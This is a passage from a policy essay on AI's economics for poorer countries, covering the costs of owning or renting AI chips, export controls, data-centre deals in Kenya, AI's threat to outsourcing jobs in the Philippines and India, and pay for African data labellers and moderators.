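Owning a chip is cheaper than renting one at the African price if the chip is in use more than about 15% of the time. At the world price, the threshold is 28%. If the chip became obsolete after three years instead of four, those thresholds would rise to 18% and 33%. Large customers can negotiate lower prices, and at $2 an hour renting would always be cheaper.

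The world price is usually the better comparison. Training can run anywhere, and a text answer from a server in Europe arrives only a fraction of a second later than one from a local server. A country needs to pay the African price only if its laws or concerns about sending data abroad keep the data on the continent. Rees attributes the African premium to scarce supply and expensive energy, but energy can't explain much of it. Even at three times Brazil's tariff, electricity would add only $0.20 an hour, while the gap is more than $6. If scarcity is the main cause, more chips on the continent should bring the price down.

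For the ministry with 100,000 users, the 76 chips would cost about $1.35 million a year to own and $1.2 million to rent at the world average. Buying the same number of tokens from a company that already serves millions of customers would be much cheaper, at $84,000 if the basic model described earlier were good enough. By owning or renting, the ministry would pay roughly a million dollars more each year for control over the model and the data. That control may be worth the extra money for HIV records, but hardly for help with lesson plans.

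### Who may buy the chips

A government that decides to buy chips may also need permission from the US government, because American companies design the leading ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years. Malagon and colleagues found that a national model needed far fewer GPUs than the limit allowed. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

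An older rule matters more to the poorest countries. From October 2023, exporters needed an American licence to send the most capable chips, including the H100, to a list of countries, most of them under a US arms embargo or considered security risks. About ten of today's 25 low-income countries were on it, including Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Yemen. Kyrgyzstan was also on the list, which may be another reason its cheap power has attracted so little investment. A country can get a licence if it has enough goodwill from the US. Armenia was on the same list, and Lokshin reports that it is installing 50,000 GPUs in a $4 billion project.

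The US government has changed its chip rules several times since then, and they can easily change again during the two years it may take to plan a purchase. Chinese chips are an alternative, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

The United States also rewards friendly suppliers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group that coordinates the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to finished chips. The early members included Japan, South Korea and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. Membership lets a government take part when the main suppliers discuss where to invest, but doesn't entitle it to a set number of chips. No low-income country has joined, although the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and, with Rwanda, much of its tantalum, a metal used in small components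 that steady the power on circuit boards. These minerals are the strongest leverage any low-income country has in negotiating for compute. The Congo could ask for chip export licences and reserved computing time in return for supplying them.

Dependence on a single company is harder to reduce through negotiation. When an investigation by Nvidia's board wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the company's market value in November 2026, *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier* (Whitehead, 2026) described how heavily African projects rely on Nvidia. A country that owns Nvidia chips can keep running them, but it still needs the company for replacements and software updates.

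### National and regional centres

A national centre gives a government the most control, and it can be small. The main danger is idle chips. A chip that is busy 5% of the time costs its owner about $40 for each hour of work. Ministers get more publicity for opening a data centre than for funding the engineers, spare parts and software that keep it useful. Governments that build such centres should therefore publish how busy the chips are, and a refusal would be a bad sign.

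Sharing chips can lower the cost of each useful hour. Suppose five countries each had enough work to keep one chip busy 14% of the time. Separately, each would pay over $14 per useful hour, but together they could keep a single chip busy 70% of the time and pay less than $3. In practice the saving would be smaller, because nurses in Malawi and Rwanda ask their questions at about the same time of day. A shared centre would also need work to run at night, such as university research or fine-tuning.

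The host also gains leverage over its partners. After Niger's army seized power in July 2023, Nigeria cut off its electricity exports to Niger, which had relied on them for most of its supply. Nigeria could have cut off Niger's access to a regional data centre on its soil in the same way. Members could reduce this risk by splitting the chips between two hosts and keeping copies of their models and data at home.

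Private firms are closer to building a regional network than governments are. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, bought 12,000 Nvidia GPUs for five African sites, including about 3,000 for Cape Town, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. Cassava's *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* lists Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco as the planned locations of the other four. None of the five countries is low-income.

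The Cape Town site is already at full capacity, according to a Bloomberg report that Popa summarises, so there is demand for compute in Africa, at least in its richer markets. Cassava is trying to raise up to $1 billion from investors in the Middle East and the United States, mostly to buy more chips, but the talks may not lead to a deal.

### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

A host government may have to promise a lot to get foreign companies to build a data centre, even though their offers usually sound as if they require none of its money. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria in Kenya. It was due to open by May 2026, but by then the developers had not broken ground.

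President William Ruto blames a shortage of electricity. At its final size of one gigawatt, the project would have needed a third of Kenya's capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, and to switch it on "we would need to shut off power for half the country", he said, as quoted in Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). But the pilot would have used only 100 megawatts, Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the state investment agency, told a technology conference, according to allAfrica. Kenya's peak demand is about 2,400 megawatts, so on paper it had enough spare capacity for the pilot. Ruto also had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was trying to raise $38 billion for energy and other big projects.

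The more convincing explanation is money. Microsoft and G42 asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and the talks broke down when it would not promise enough, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Okoth also calls the division of risk the main obstacle, and says the guarantees would have made taxpayers liable for a private investment. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that Kenyan businesses alone would not have bought enough capacity to fill a centre of that size. Microsoft therefore wanted Kenya to pay for the idle hours in the formula above.

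Microsoft has not formally cancelled the project but may shrink it. In September 2026 *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described it as the company's most stalled project in Africa. Smaller projects are moving ahead. Oracle is close to opening a cloud region in an existing local data centre in Nairobi, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* (2026). Airtel is building a $150 million centre outside the city, though Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City* reports that its opening has been delayed to July 2027.

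If Kenya could not meet Microsoft's terms, Malawi has little hope of meeting similar ones. Foreign investors mostly choose places outside Africa anyway. Companies announced roughly $800 billion of cross-border data-centre investment between 2016 and September 2025, according to figures in Aykut and colleagues. Africa accounted for $33 billion of this, about a quarter of which came from African firms. Nigeria and South Africa attracted over $5 billion each.

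A big foreign centre can also strain the local electricity supply. Rwanda's power stations can produce about 406 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt centre would use about a quarter of that. Aykut and colleagues warn that such demand can bring more power cuts and higher bills for households where the grid is weak. Some governments make the companies pay for grid upgrades. Oregon, for example, has a separate tariff for very large users so that the cost does not fall on homes.

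### Guaranteed cloud access

A government could instead sign a guaranteed-access contract. The provider would reserve a fixed number of GPU-hours a year at a fixed price and give long notice, perhaps a year, before ending the service. The government could move its models and data elsewhere at any time. A donor could pay, since $1 million buys about 137,000 GPU-hours at the world average price, enough to run 15 chips all year.

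The closest thing to sharing so far is a programme announced by the Rockefeller Foundation (2025), in which Cassava gives several of the foundation's grantees access to its chips. The grantees work in eight countries, of which Ethiopia, Liberia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone are low-income. The programme reaches poor countries without building anything in them. But it serves charities the foundation already supports, and they have no claim to the service once the programme ends. Charities that rely on credits from AI companies have no lasting claim to service either.

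A contract also protects a government only as far as courts will enforce it, and sanctions can suddenly override it. These risks make the backup copy of an open-weight model described earlier more valuable, but the government also needs a small server that can run the model for the most important services.

### Which arrangement fits which country

| Kind of country | Examples | What fits best |
|---|---|---|
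| Small economy with a weak grid | Burundi, Malawi | Guaranteed cloud access, with a small local server for sensitive records |
| Large population or spare electricity | Ethiopia, Uganda | A share in a regional centre, possibly as its host |
| At war or under sanctions | Afghanistan, Sudan | Small models on ordinary laptops and phones |
| Large middle-income economy | Brazil, India, Nigeria | Subsidised chips at home, and perhaps a national model |

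The case for renting is clearest in small economies. Burundi would struggle to keep even a modest cluster busy, and the money it saved by renting could pay for power lines and phone masts that its people lack.

Ethiopia is a harder case. It looks like a natural host for its neighbours because it has well over 100 million people and electricity to sell from its huge new dam on the Nile. But after the long shutdown of phones and internet in Tigray, they would want to know that its government could not cut them off too. In Lokshin's model, this kind of distrust keeps cheap producers out of the market. Ethiopia could offer to put the centre under a board that the members appoint jointly, with a second site abroad.

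In countries at war or under sanctions, cloud providers may withdraw, chip exporters may not get licences, and whichever army controls a city could take over its data centre. A small model running on a health worker's laptop will keep working when the network goes down.

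## Jobs in outsourcing economies

A cheap AI model that could advise a nurse in Malawi can also answer questions from an American bank's customers. For decades, the easiest way for banks to cut the cost of answering those questions was to hire educated workers in Manila or Bengaluru for a fraction of an American wage. Some countries have built whole industries on this wage difference. They could get better clinics and schools from AI and still end up poorer if it replaces those workers.

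### What is at stake

An outsourcing economy earns a large part of its income from call centres, back-office work or IT services sold to foreign firms. The Philippines is the clearest example. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to the economist JC Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). About 1.68 million of them worked in contact centres, which handle calls, emails and chats for other companies' customers. AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, calculates that the industry's revenue in 2024 was equivalent to 8.2% of the country's output. Only the money that Filipinos abroad send home brings in more foreign currency.

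The industry depends heavily on American clients, who make up about three quarters of the total, according to a World Bank case study summarised in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). Most of the contact centre companies are foreign-owned, so much of the profit already leaves the country. If these companies replace Filipino staff with software that foreign firms develop and host, more of the revenue will leave too.

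India sells higher-skilled work than the Philippines, the other of the two "outsourcing giants" in CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026). Its technology services industry earns about $283 billion a year and employs 5.8 million people, according to the newsletter Under Development.

Kenya and Rwanda have much smaller outsourcing industries. In Kenya, IT, finance and professional services accounted for only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, the World Bank reports, though many of those firms serve Kenyan customers. Some Kenyans also label data or moderate content for AI companies. For these workers, pay and working conditions are the more pressing concern. Rwanda, the only low-income country of the four, has been trying to attract foreign call centre companies, but its industry is still small.

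### Why countries without call centres also lose

Burundi and Niger have almost no outsourcing jobs, but they could lose the chance to use outsourcing as a route out of poverty.

*Under Development* argues that every country with a long period of rapid growth since 1950 achieved it through exports. Customers at home are too few and too poor to support large new industries. A country also needs foreign currency to import machinery and fuel, and if it borrows that currency instead of earning it, it can run out, as Sri Lanka did in 2022. Exporters also learn from demanding customers. In a trial in Egypt, rug workshops randomly chosen to receive foreign orders reported 16–26% higher profits and eventually made better rugs on the same looms.

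Factories used to provide most of these export jobs, but they now need fewer workers. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024, while employment in the industry stayed flat. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, manufacturing's share of jobs began to fall only when income per person reached about $35,000 in today's money. In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, it began to fall at about $1,800.

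Jobs are easy to move abroad if the worker does them entirely on a computer and the client can check the results from a distance, but these features also make the jobs easier to automate. Office work for foreign clients had looked like a substitute for export manufacturing because it needs neither a port nor a factory.

AI might help some countries win outsourcing work instead of shutting them out. The World Bank cites research suggesting that good machine translation could help countries sell services across language barriers. A French-speaking call centre in Niger could then compete for customers in Texas. But software that can follow a customer's complaint well enough to translate it can often answer it too. Niger would need to win the harder cases, and it has few experienced staff to handle them.

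### The evidence that jobs are still growing

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping the outsourcing industry grow (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). He cites figures from the Philippine industry association showing that employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. He also cites national unemployment rates, which fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026 in the Philippines, and from around 7% to 6% in India. Slok argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the effects would appear first in these two countries.

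Slok explains the growth with the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use, because steam power had become worth using in more places. Slok expects companies to respond to cheaper customer service in the same way, by serving more customers through more channels.

Slok's figure of 2 million matches the whole outsourcing industry, not just call centres, but contact centres also grew, adding about 60,000 workers in 2025. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that foreign firms are still opening offices, including a Concentrix site in Quezon City that the company expects to create 4,000 jobs.

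There is also good evidence that AI can make these workers more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and his colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, they resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The newest agents improved by 34%, while the most skilled barely changed. Higher productivity gives clients a stronger reason to outsource work to the Philippines.

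The employment figures are the strongest part of Slok's case, but they can't show whether firms would have hired more people without AI. Punongbayan makes this point in The Straits Times, noting that firms may be cutting some jobs while adding others.

### What an unemployment rate cannot detect

Slok's unemployment figures are much weaker evidence. They start in 2021, when the pandemic had closed businesses across both countries, so the rate would probably have fallen afterwards with or without AI.

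The industry is also too small to change the national unemployment rate much. It accounts for 3.8% of Philippine employment, according to AMRO, in a labour force of roughly 50 million. If a tenth of the industry's workers lost their jobs and none found other work, about 190,000 people would become unemployed, and the rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points.

Ordinary fluctuations in unemployment are larger than that. An earlier version of Rogelberg's article put Philippine unemployment at about 4% in March 2026, compared with about 5% in July. If these rounded figures are roughly right, the difference is about half a million people, equal to more than a quarter of the outsourcing workforce. Changes in India's outsourcing industry are even harder to detect, because its 5.8 million workers make up only about 1% of the labour force.

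People who lose these jobs may not appear in the unemployment figures. Few Filipinos can afford to wait for another office job, so a former call centre agent may start driving a motorcycle taxi or selling food. The official survey counts anyone who worked for at least an hour in the previous week as employed. Others may go abroad and leave the Philippine labour force.

Philippine law also allows employers to keep staff for up to six months without giving them work, an arrangement called "floating status". Ammachchi reports that the American company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 call centre workers. Former employees linked their job losses to Verizon ending its contract. The case may have nothing to do with AI, but it shows that an outsourcing company can leave many people without work before a layoff appears in the statistics.

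### The entry-level jobs that disappear first

The slowdown in job growth is more worrying. The Philippine outsourcing industry added 135,000 jobs in 2023, 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, according to Under Development. It is still growing, but it has fewer new jobs for the roughly 850,000 students who graduate each year.

India's largest IT firms hired around 600,000 new graduates in the 2022 financial year and 120,000 in 2025. The share of the industry's workers who were under 30 fell from 60% to 51% in three years. The five largest firms together added almost no staff, net of departures, in the last nine months of 2025, compared with nearly 18,000 in the same months of 2024. One reason was that the biggest, Tata Consultancy Services, was cutting about 2% of its staff. The company blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the cause.

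The pandemic makes these figures hard to interpret. Western companies bought a great deal of IT work in 2021, and Indian firms hired far more graduates than usual. Some of the later fall in hiring would have happened anyway.

The World Bank tried to separate the effect of AI from these other causes in South Asia by comparing job advertisements from 196,202 firms before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Postings by firms where AI could do much of the work fell about 1.6% relative to postings by firms where it could do little. The drop was larger at multinationals and firms with foreign customers than at purely local firms.

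One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing outsourced work, but it would also appear if foreign clients had cut their technology budgets, as many did when American interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023. The study is therefore evidence that AI had an effect, but its estimate of the size of that effect is uncertain.

Monthly listings for the South Asian office jobs that AI can most easily take over fell by about 20%. This is much larger than the previous figure, but the two are compatible because the previous figure compares firms with each other across all their hiring, while this one covers only the most vulnerable occupations. In India, entry-level jobs accounted for a disproportionate share of the fall.

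The World Bank reports a study of online job advertisements in 84 countries. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for the jobs easiest to replace with AI fell sharply in high-income countries, but the change in poorer countries was small and could have been due to chance. Some studies of outsourcing find that AI increases it, some find no effect and others find a decrease. The clearest decline is in freelance work, where one large online platform reported a 39% drop in jobs outsourced to developing countries in 2025.

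To study which Filipino workers are most vulnerable to AI, International Monetary Fund (IMF) researchers rated each occupation on how much of the work AI could do and whether it was more likely to help the worker or replace them. Using these ratings and workforce data, they classed about a third of jobs as highly exposed and 14% as at risk of replacement. Call centres had the highest share of jobs at risk, and the most exposed workers were women in well-paid service jobs, according to a column in The Manila Times. The researchers also found that firms adopting automation had tended to hire people rather than dismiss them.

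A rating of this kind suggests where to look, but it measures what AI could do, not what employers have done with it. Figures on outsourcing employment by age would settle the question in the Philippines, but the column points out that nobody has published them. In the United States, where such figures exist, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while older developers gained jobs. Customer support showed the same split.

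The column also describes how AI can cut jobs without being recorded as the cause. A worker it calls Jose spent over a decade at a large outsourcing firm, which automated his department's reports, froze outside hiring and eventually eliminated half of the department, but recorded the losses as redundancies. One person's account proves little about the industry, but the labour ministry could check it. Philippine law already lists the installation of labour-saving devices as a separate ground for dismissal, with the same minimum severance pay as redundancy. Employers would therefore save no severance pay by concealing automation, and the ministry could require them to report it.

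### The arithmetic of a call centre

Much of the dispute is about a few numbers that contact centres know and rarely publish. The number of agents a centre needs is

*N* = *C* × *m* × (1 − *a*) / *T*

where *C* is the number of customer contacts a month, *m* the minutes an agent spends on each, *a* the share of contacts that AI handles alone and *T* the minutes an agent has for customers each month.

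A contact centre that receives a million contacts a month, at ten minutes each, needs 1,667 agents if each agent has 6,000 minutes a month. If AI handles 30% of contacts, the centre needs only 1,167 agents. To keep all 1,667, contacts would have to grow to 1.43 million a month (1 million ÷ 0.7).

The required growth also depends on how long people spend on each contact they still handle. If AI suggests replies that make agents 15% faster, as in the study of support agents, each agent can handle more contacts and demand has to grow further. But AI probably takes the easy questions first, so the remaining contacts may take longer, which would protect jobs.

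| Share of contacts AI handles | Growth needed if minutes per contact stay the same | Growth needed if agents are 15% faster | Growth needed if remaining contacts take 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 28% | None, and contacts could fall by 7% |
| 30% | 43% | 64% | 19% |
| 50% | 100% | 130% | 67% |
| Two thirds | 200% | 245% | 150% |

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. Shares in the world's largest call centre company fell by more than a quarter that morning. Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service after its chief executive acknowledged that quality had suffered. Automating two thirds of chats may therefore have been too much for good service in 2024, but models have improved a great deal since then.

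The effect on jobs depends on how quickly AI's share of contacts grows, as well as how large it becomes. If contacts grow by 5% a year, they take a little over seven years to grow by 43%, which would offset a 30% AI share. Jobs would hold steady if AI took seven years to reach that share, but they would fall if it took three.

The Jevons paradox requires demand to respond strongly to price. Suppose AI handles 30% of contacts for free and clients receive the whole saving, so the average contact becomes 30% cheaper. To keep the same number of agents busy, clients would have to buy 43% more contacts and spend as much in total as before. That is possible if companies start offering support in new languages or to customers they used to ignore. It is less likely for a bank's lost-card line, since people don't lose more cards when calls become cheaper.

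Philippine employment could also grow because jobs move there from the United States. Call centre workers earn roughly $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States, according to Rogelberg. If AI helps Filipino agents do work that Americans used to do, jobs can move to Manila even while the worldwide total falls. Slok's figures fit both this explanation and the Jevons paradox. Growth from relocation is less secure, because it lasts only while there are American jobs left to move.

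Low wages also protect these jobs less than they once did. Philippine contact centres earned $33.9 billion in 2025, or about $20,000 per worker. If a worker is paid for 1,900 hours a year and handles six contacts an hour, the client pays about $1.80 per contact. Salesforce, an American software company, launched its AI customer service agents in 2024 at $2 a conversation. A text conversation of ten exchanges needs roughly 20,000 tokens, which would cost about ten cents at the $5 per million tokens used earlier for a stronger model. Software companies therefore have a lot of room to undercut human contact centres.

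### What the industry itself expects

In July 2026 the Philippine industry association, IBPAP, cut its targets for 2028. Ammachchi gives the old targets and the new employment range. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) gives the new revenue range.

| Year and forecast | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $40 billion | 1.90 million | $21,100 |
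| 2028, old target | $59 billion | 2.50 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new target, high | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new target, low | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

At the low end, the industry would employ 50,000 fewer workers than in 2025 while earning over $3 billion more. The high end would require jobs to grow by about 4% a year, close to the latest rate, which was 3.7% in 2025 according to The Straits Times and 4.4% according to Ammachchi. Punongbayan sees the lower target as partly a correction of the old one, which would have required growth of 9.6% a year.

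The last column gives him some support. Revenue per worker in 2028 is nearly the same in the old and new forecasts, so IBPAP mostly expects to sell less than it once hoped, rather than sell the same amount with far fewer people. But AI could still be the cause of the lower sales if it pushes down the price of each contact.

American politics could also reduce the industry's sales. Members of both parties in Congress back a Keep Call Centers in America bill, and the US communications regulator has proposed rules to bring call centre work back to the United States. Punongbayan thinks clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any of these measures take effect. The industry's totals would not separate job losses caused by such a policy from those caused by AI.

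### Few jobs, but middle-class ones

By the World Bank estimates given earlier, about one job in 22 (4.5%) is at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with about one in seven (14.2%) in high-income countries. The share in low-income countries alone is smaller, probably below 1%.

These figures count every job equally, so they can understate the risk to poorer countries. A subsistence farmer and a payroll clerk each count as one job, although the clerk earns far more, pays income tax and may support several relatives.

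In poorer countries, the vulnerable jobs are often formal, better-quality service jobs, according to a study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, as reported by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. In Latin America, the jobs that could benefit from generative AI are "typical middle-class jobs", held mostly by educated people in cities, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The same groups therefore stand to gain and lose the most, while poor farmers stand to gain or lose little.

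The harm may also come before the gains. eTrade for all, reporting on the ILO study, says that workers in jobs AI can automate are usually already online, even in poor countries. Many of those whom AI could help still lack a reliable connection. A company can replace a clerk in Kigali as soon as its software is ready, but AI can't help a shopkeeper in a Rwandan village until she has a phone and a signal.

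The estimates will also change as AI improves. In one World Bank scenario, AI becomes able to do much more manual work, and over half of employment in low- and middle-income countries becomes exposed by 2035. The 4.5% figure covers only generative AI, not factory robots, which matter more to a country such as Ethiopia that hoped to grow by making clothes.

Describing outsourcing and other exposed service jobs as a small part of the workforce is therefore correct but misleading. If the Philippines lost 10% of its outsourcing jobs, its national unemployment rate might barely change, but the effect on taxes, rents and graduates' prospects could be much larger.

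### Moving to more skilled work

The Philippines has shifted its outsourcing strategy from expanding headcount to developing workers' AI skills and more valuable services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Quiambao (2026) reports in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* that the country's contact centre association argues AI is already creating new services and new kinds of job, such as AI trainer and AI ethicist.

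Foreign companies' own specialist offices, which do work such as finance and analysis for the parent company, have so far created just over 20,000 jobs in the Philippines, about one for every 80 in contact centres. There will not be enough AI ethics jobs for all 1.68 million contact-centre workers. The plan could still work for many experienced agents who move into healthcare administration or complex support, but fewer beginners will get the simple jobs where those agents learned their skills.

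Punongbayan asks what workers are supposed to "upskill into". He wants the government and industry to identify jobs that trainees can realistically get, and to judge training by whether people find work, keep it and earn more. He also wants firms to offer paid apprenticeships, because a company that automates its simplest calls may have no experienced staff to promote ten years later.

AMRO recommends more retraining under a national jobs law, better internet connections, cheaper utilities and fewer limits on foreign ownership. It also supports the government's proposal to raise education spending from an average of 3.2% of national output over the past decade to 4%. These are reasonable ways to attract more skilled work, but better schools will not help agents who lose their jobs next year.

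In its 2025 *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, warned that employment in technology and customer services could shrink by 2031. It argued that a national programme for AI skills could instead create up to 4 million jobs. The wide gap between these outcomes shows how uncertain the forecasts are. The better outcome also depends on India winning new work that other countries want too.

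### Retraining has a modest record

Governments and companies usually offer retraining first, but the results have often been disappointing. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), a review of randomised trials by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, only about two more found work than would have done without it. Most of the trials involved young or unemployed people, so experienced call centre agents with good English might do better. Even so, a plan to retrain 100,000 agents should not assume that all of them will find jobs as a result.

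Some programmes report much better results. ALX South Africa, a private technology school, says 85% of its graduates found jobs. That figure has no comparison group, and the school may attract people who would have found work anyway. The World Bank reports that workers in the United States who learned skills they could use in many jobs earned more than those who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI. This suggests teaching outsourcing workers accounting or project management rather than giving them a short course in a particular chatbot.

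Brazil's industrial training service designs its courses with employers and enrols 2.2 million students a year. The World Bank credits it with raising employment and recommends linking public training money to skills that employers want. Outsourcing companies could help by telling training colleges which vacancies they expect to fill, but they may not know this more than a year ahead.

Funding is another problem. High-income countries spend up to 0.35% of national output on programmes to help people find work, while upper-middle-income countries spend less than 0.10% and poorer countries spend even less. In the Philippines, 0.10% would be about $460 million a year. If a tenth of the outsourcing workforce lost their jobs in one year, this budget would provide about $2,400 for each of them, or ten months' pay at the lowest call centre wage, but only if the government spent nothing on anyone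 else. A tax on AI could add to the budget, though the Philippines would struggle to collect it from companies abroad.

### Insurance for people who lose their jobs

Displaced workers also need an income while they retrain or look for work. Social insurance coverage is generally low in developing countries, according to the World Bank, and hardly any unemployed people in low-income countries receive benefits.

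Filipino outsourcing workers are better protected than most, because their jobs are usually formal. If they lose their jobs through no fault of their own, the national social security system pays half of their insured monthly salary for up to two months. Workers need at least 36 monthly contributions to be eligible, so recent graduates, who are probably at greatest risk, often don't qualify. Severance pay also favours long-serving workers.

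Labour unions have proposed a Magna Carta for BPO (business process outsourcing) Workers, which would stop employers from using floating status to leave people without work when a foreign client cancels. The law would help workers whether AI or American politics caused the cancellation. It would also raise costs for companies that can move elsewhere, so the government would have to judge how much protection it could require without driving them away.

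India's state insurance scheme for employees pays workers who lose their jobs half their earnings for up to 90 days, but it covers only people earning up to 21,000 rupees a month, about $250. Many new IT graduates earn more than that, so they are not covered. A labour law that took effect in November 2025 requires employers to pay 15 days' wages into a retraining fund for each worker they retrench. This is a useful start, but that amount is unlikely to pay for training for a new career.

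Rwanda would do better to build protection now, while the industry is small, than to wait until thousands of families depend on it. The government could require call centres to insure new staff in return for the tax breaks they often receive. Any offices and training it funds should also be useful for other work, since nobody knows how many calls people will still be answering in ten years.

### What AI companies have offered

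AI companies have mostly offered training. Microsoft pledged in 2024 to help 2.5 million people in Southeast Asia gain AI skills by the end of 2025, and its Mesh platform reaches over a million very small business owners in Kenya each month. The OpenAI Foundation has reserved no share of its planned spending on jobs for poor countries.

A training course open to everyone may never reach a dismissed call centre worker, and it doesn't pay her rent. Adjustment support for people who lose their jobs would name the workers or the country it covers, provide income or a job placement, and last long enough for people to find new work. Training targets that count enrolments do not meet this standard.

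Some companies that sell AI to call centres have an interest in sounding optimistic. Salesforce expects AI to automate repetitive work in the Philippines and free employees for more complex tasks (Calimag 2026, *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs*). In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut 4,000 of its own customer service jobs because "I need less heads." Both outcomes are possible at once, with some workers moving to harder tasks while others lose their jobs.

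Before paying anyone, AI companies could help outsourcing economies by publishing the share of customer service contacts that their systems resolve without a person, by language and region. The Philippine and Rwandan governments now have to guess this share, which is *a* in the headcount formula. Regional figures would not expose any client's business. If the share rose from 10% to 30% in two years, the Philippine government would have a reason to expand unemployment insurance well before the job losses appeared in its own statistics.

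## Fair terms for the data and labour that AI is built from

AI threatens some office jobs in poor countries, but it also depends on workers there. People in Nairobi, Manila and Antananarivo prepare many of the examples that models learn from, though the AI companies that use this work do not employ them. Other people supply recordings, records and documents for training, often without knowing it. Fair terms would let both groups bargain over the price, refuse, and get compensation if the work or the use of their data harmed them.

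### What labellers and moderators do

A data labeller labels each example with the answer a model should learn to give. For a driverless car, she outlines every pedestrian in a video frame. For a chatbot, she may read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the chatbot until the second model rates its answers highly.

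A content moderator looks at posts that users or software have flagged and decides whether they break a platform's rules. Some of these posts show torture, suicide or the abuse of children. Moderators' decisions can also train automatic filters, so the job overlaps with data labelling.

AI companies usually buy data work through intermediaries. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has its main workforce in Nairobi, employ people in offices. Online platforms such as Remotasks, owned by the American company Scale AI, pay freelancers by the task. Meta relies on outsourcing firms in Kenya, according to SOMO's *Kenya*. The African Content Moderators Union and a Swiss nonprofit, Personaldata.io, traced data work from 39 African countries to subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and on to clients such as Meta and OpenAI.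 Only four of the subcontractors were in Africa, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the research.

Workers at the far end of this chain, such as freelancers in the Philippines, can lose their income through decisions they never hear about and cannot influence. Scale AI used to supply Google, Meta and OpenAI. When Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale in June 2025, OpenAI was already winding down its work with the firm and Google was planning to leave, according to Fortune (2025).

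### What OpenAI paid and what workers received

In the best-documented contract, Sama's staff in Nairobi labelled violent and sexual text from late 2021 so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. A TIME investigation in January 2023, which BigDATAwire summarised, found that the labellers earned less than $2 an hour, while the contract price was $12.50 an hour. Sama disputed the pay figures and gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

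| Take-home pay per hour | Who gave the figure | Share of the $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.32, for a junior labeller | TIME | 11% |
| $2.00, for a quality checker who met every target | TIME | 16% |
| $3.74, the most anyone could earn | Sama | 30% |

Sama's profit was smaller than the gap between the $12.50 an hour and workers' pay, because the pay figures are after tax and Sama said the rate also covered offices, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers. But a raise would have cost little compared with the $29 billion valuation at which OpenAI was then negotiating with investors. The agreements were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at that rate, so paying every worker an extra $2 an hour would have added $32,000, or 16%, before tax.

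### Pay, hours and psychological harm

The moderators suing Meta in Kenya say they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Prices in Kenya are roughly a third of American ones, which would account for a threefold difference in pay, but the alleged gap is eight- to ninefold.

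Freelancers in the Philippines have complained about unreliable pay as much as low pay. The Washington Post interviewed 36 Remotasks workers in 2023, and 34 of them said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. Many earned less than the minimum wage, which was $6 to $10 a day depending on the region.

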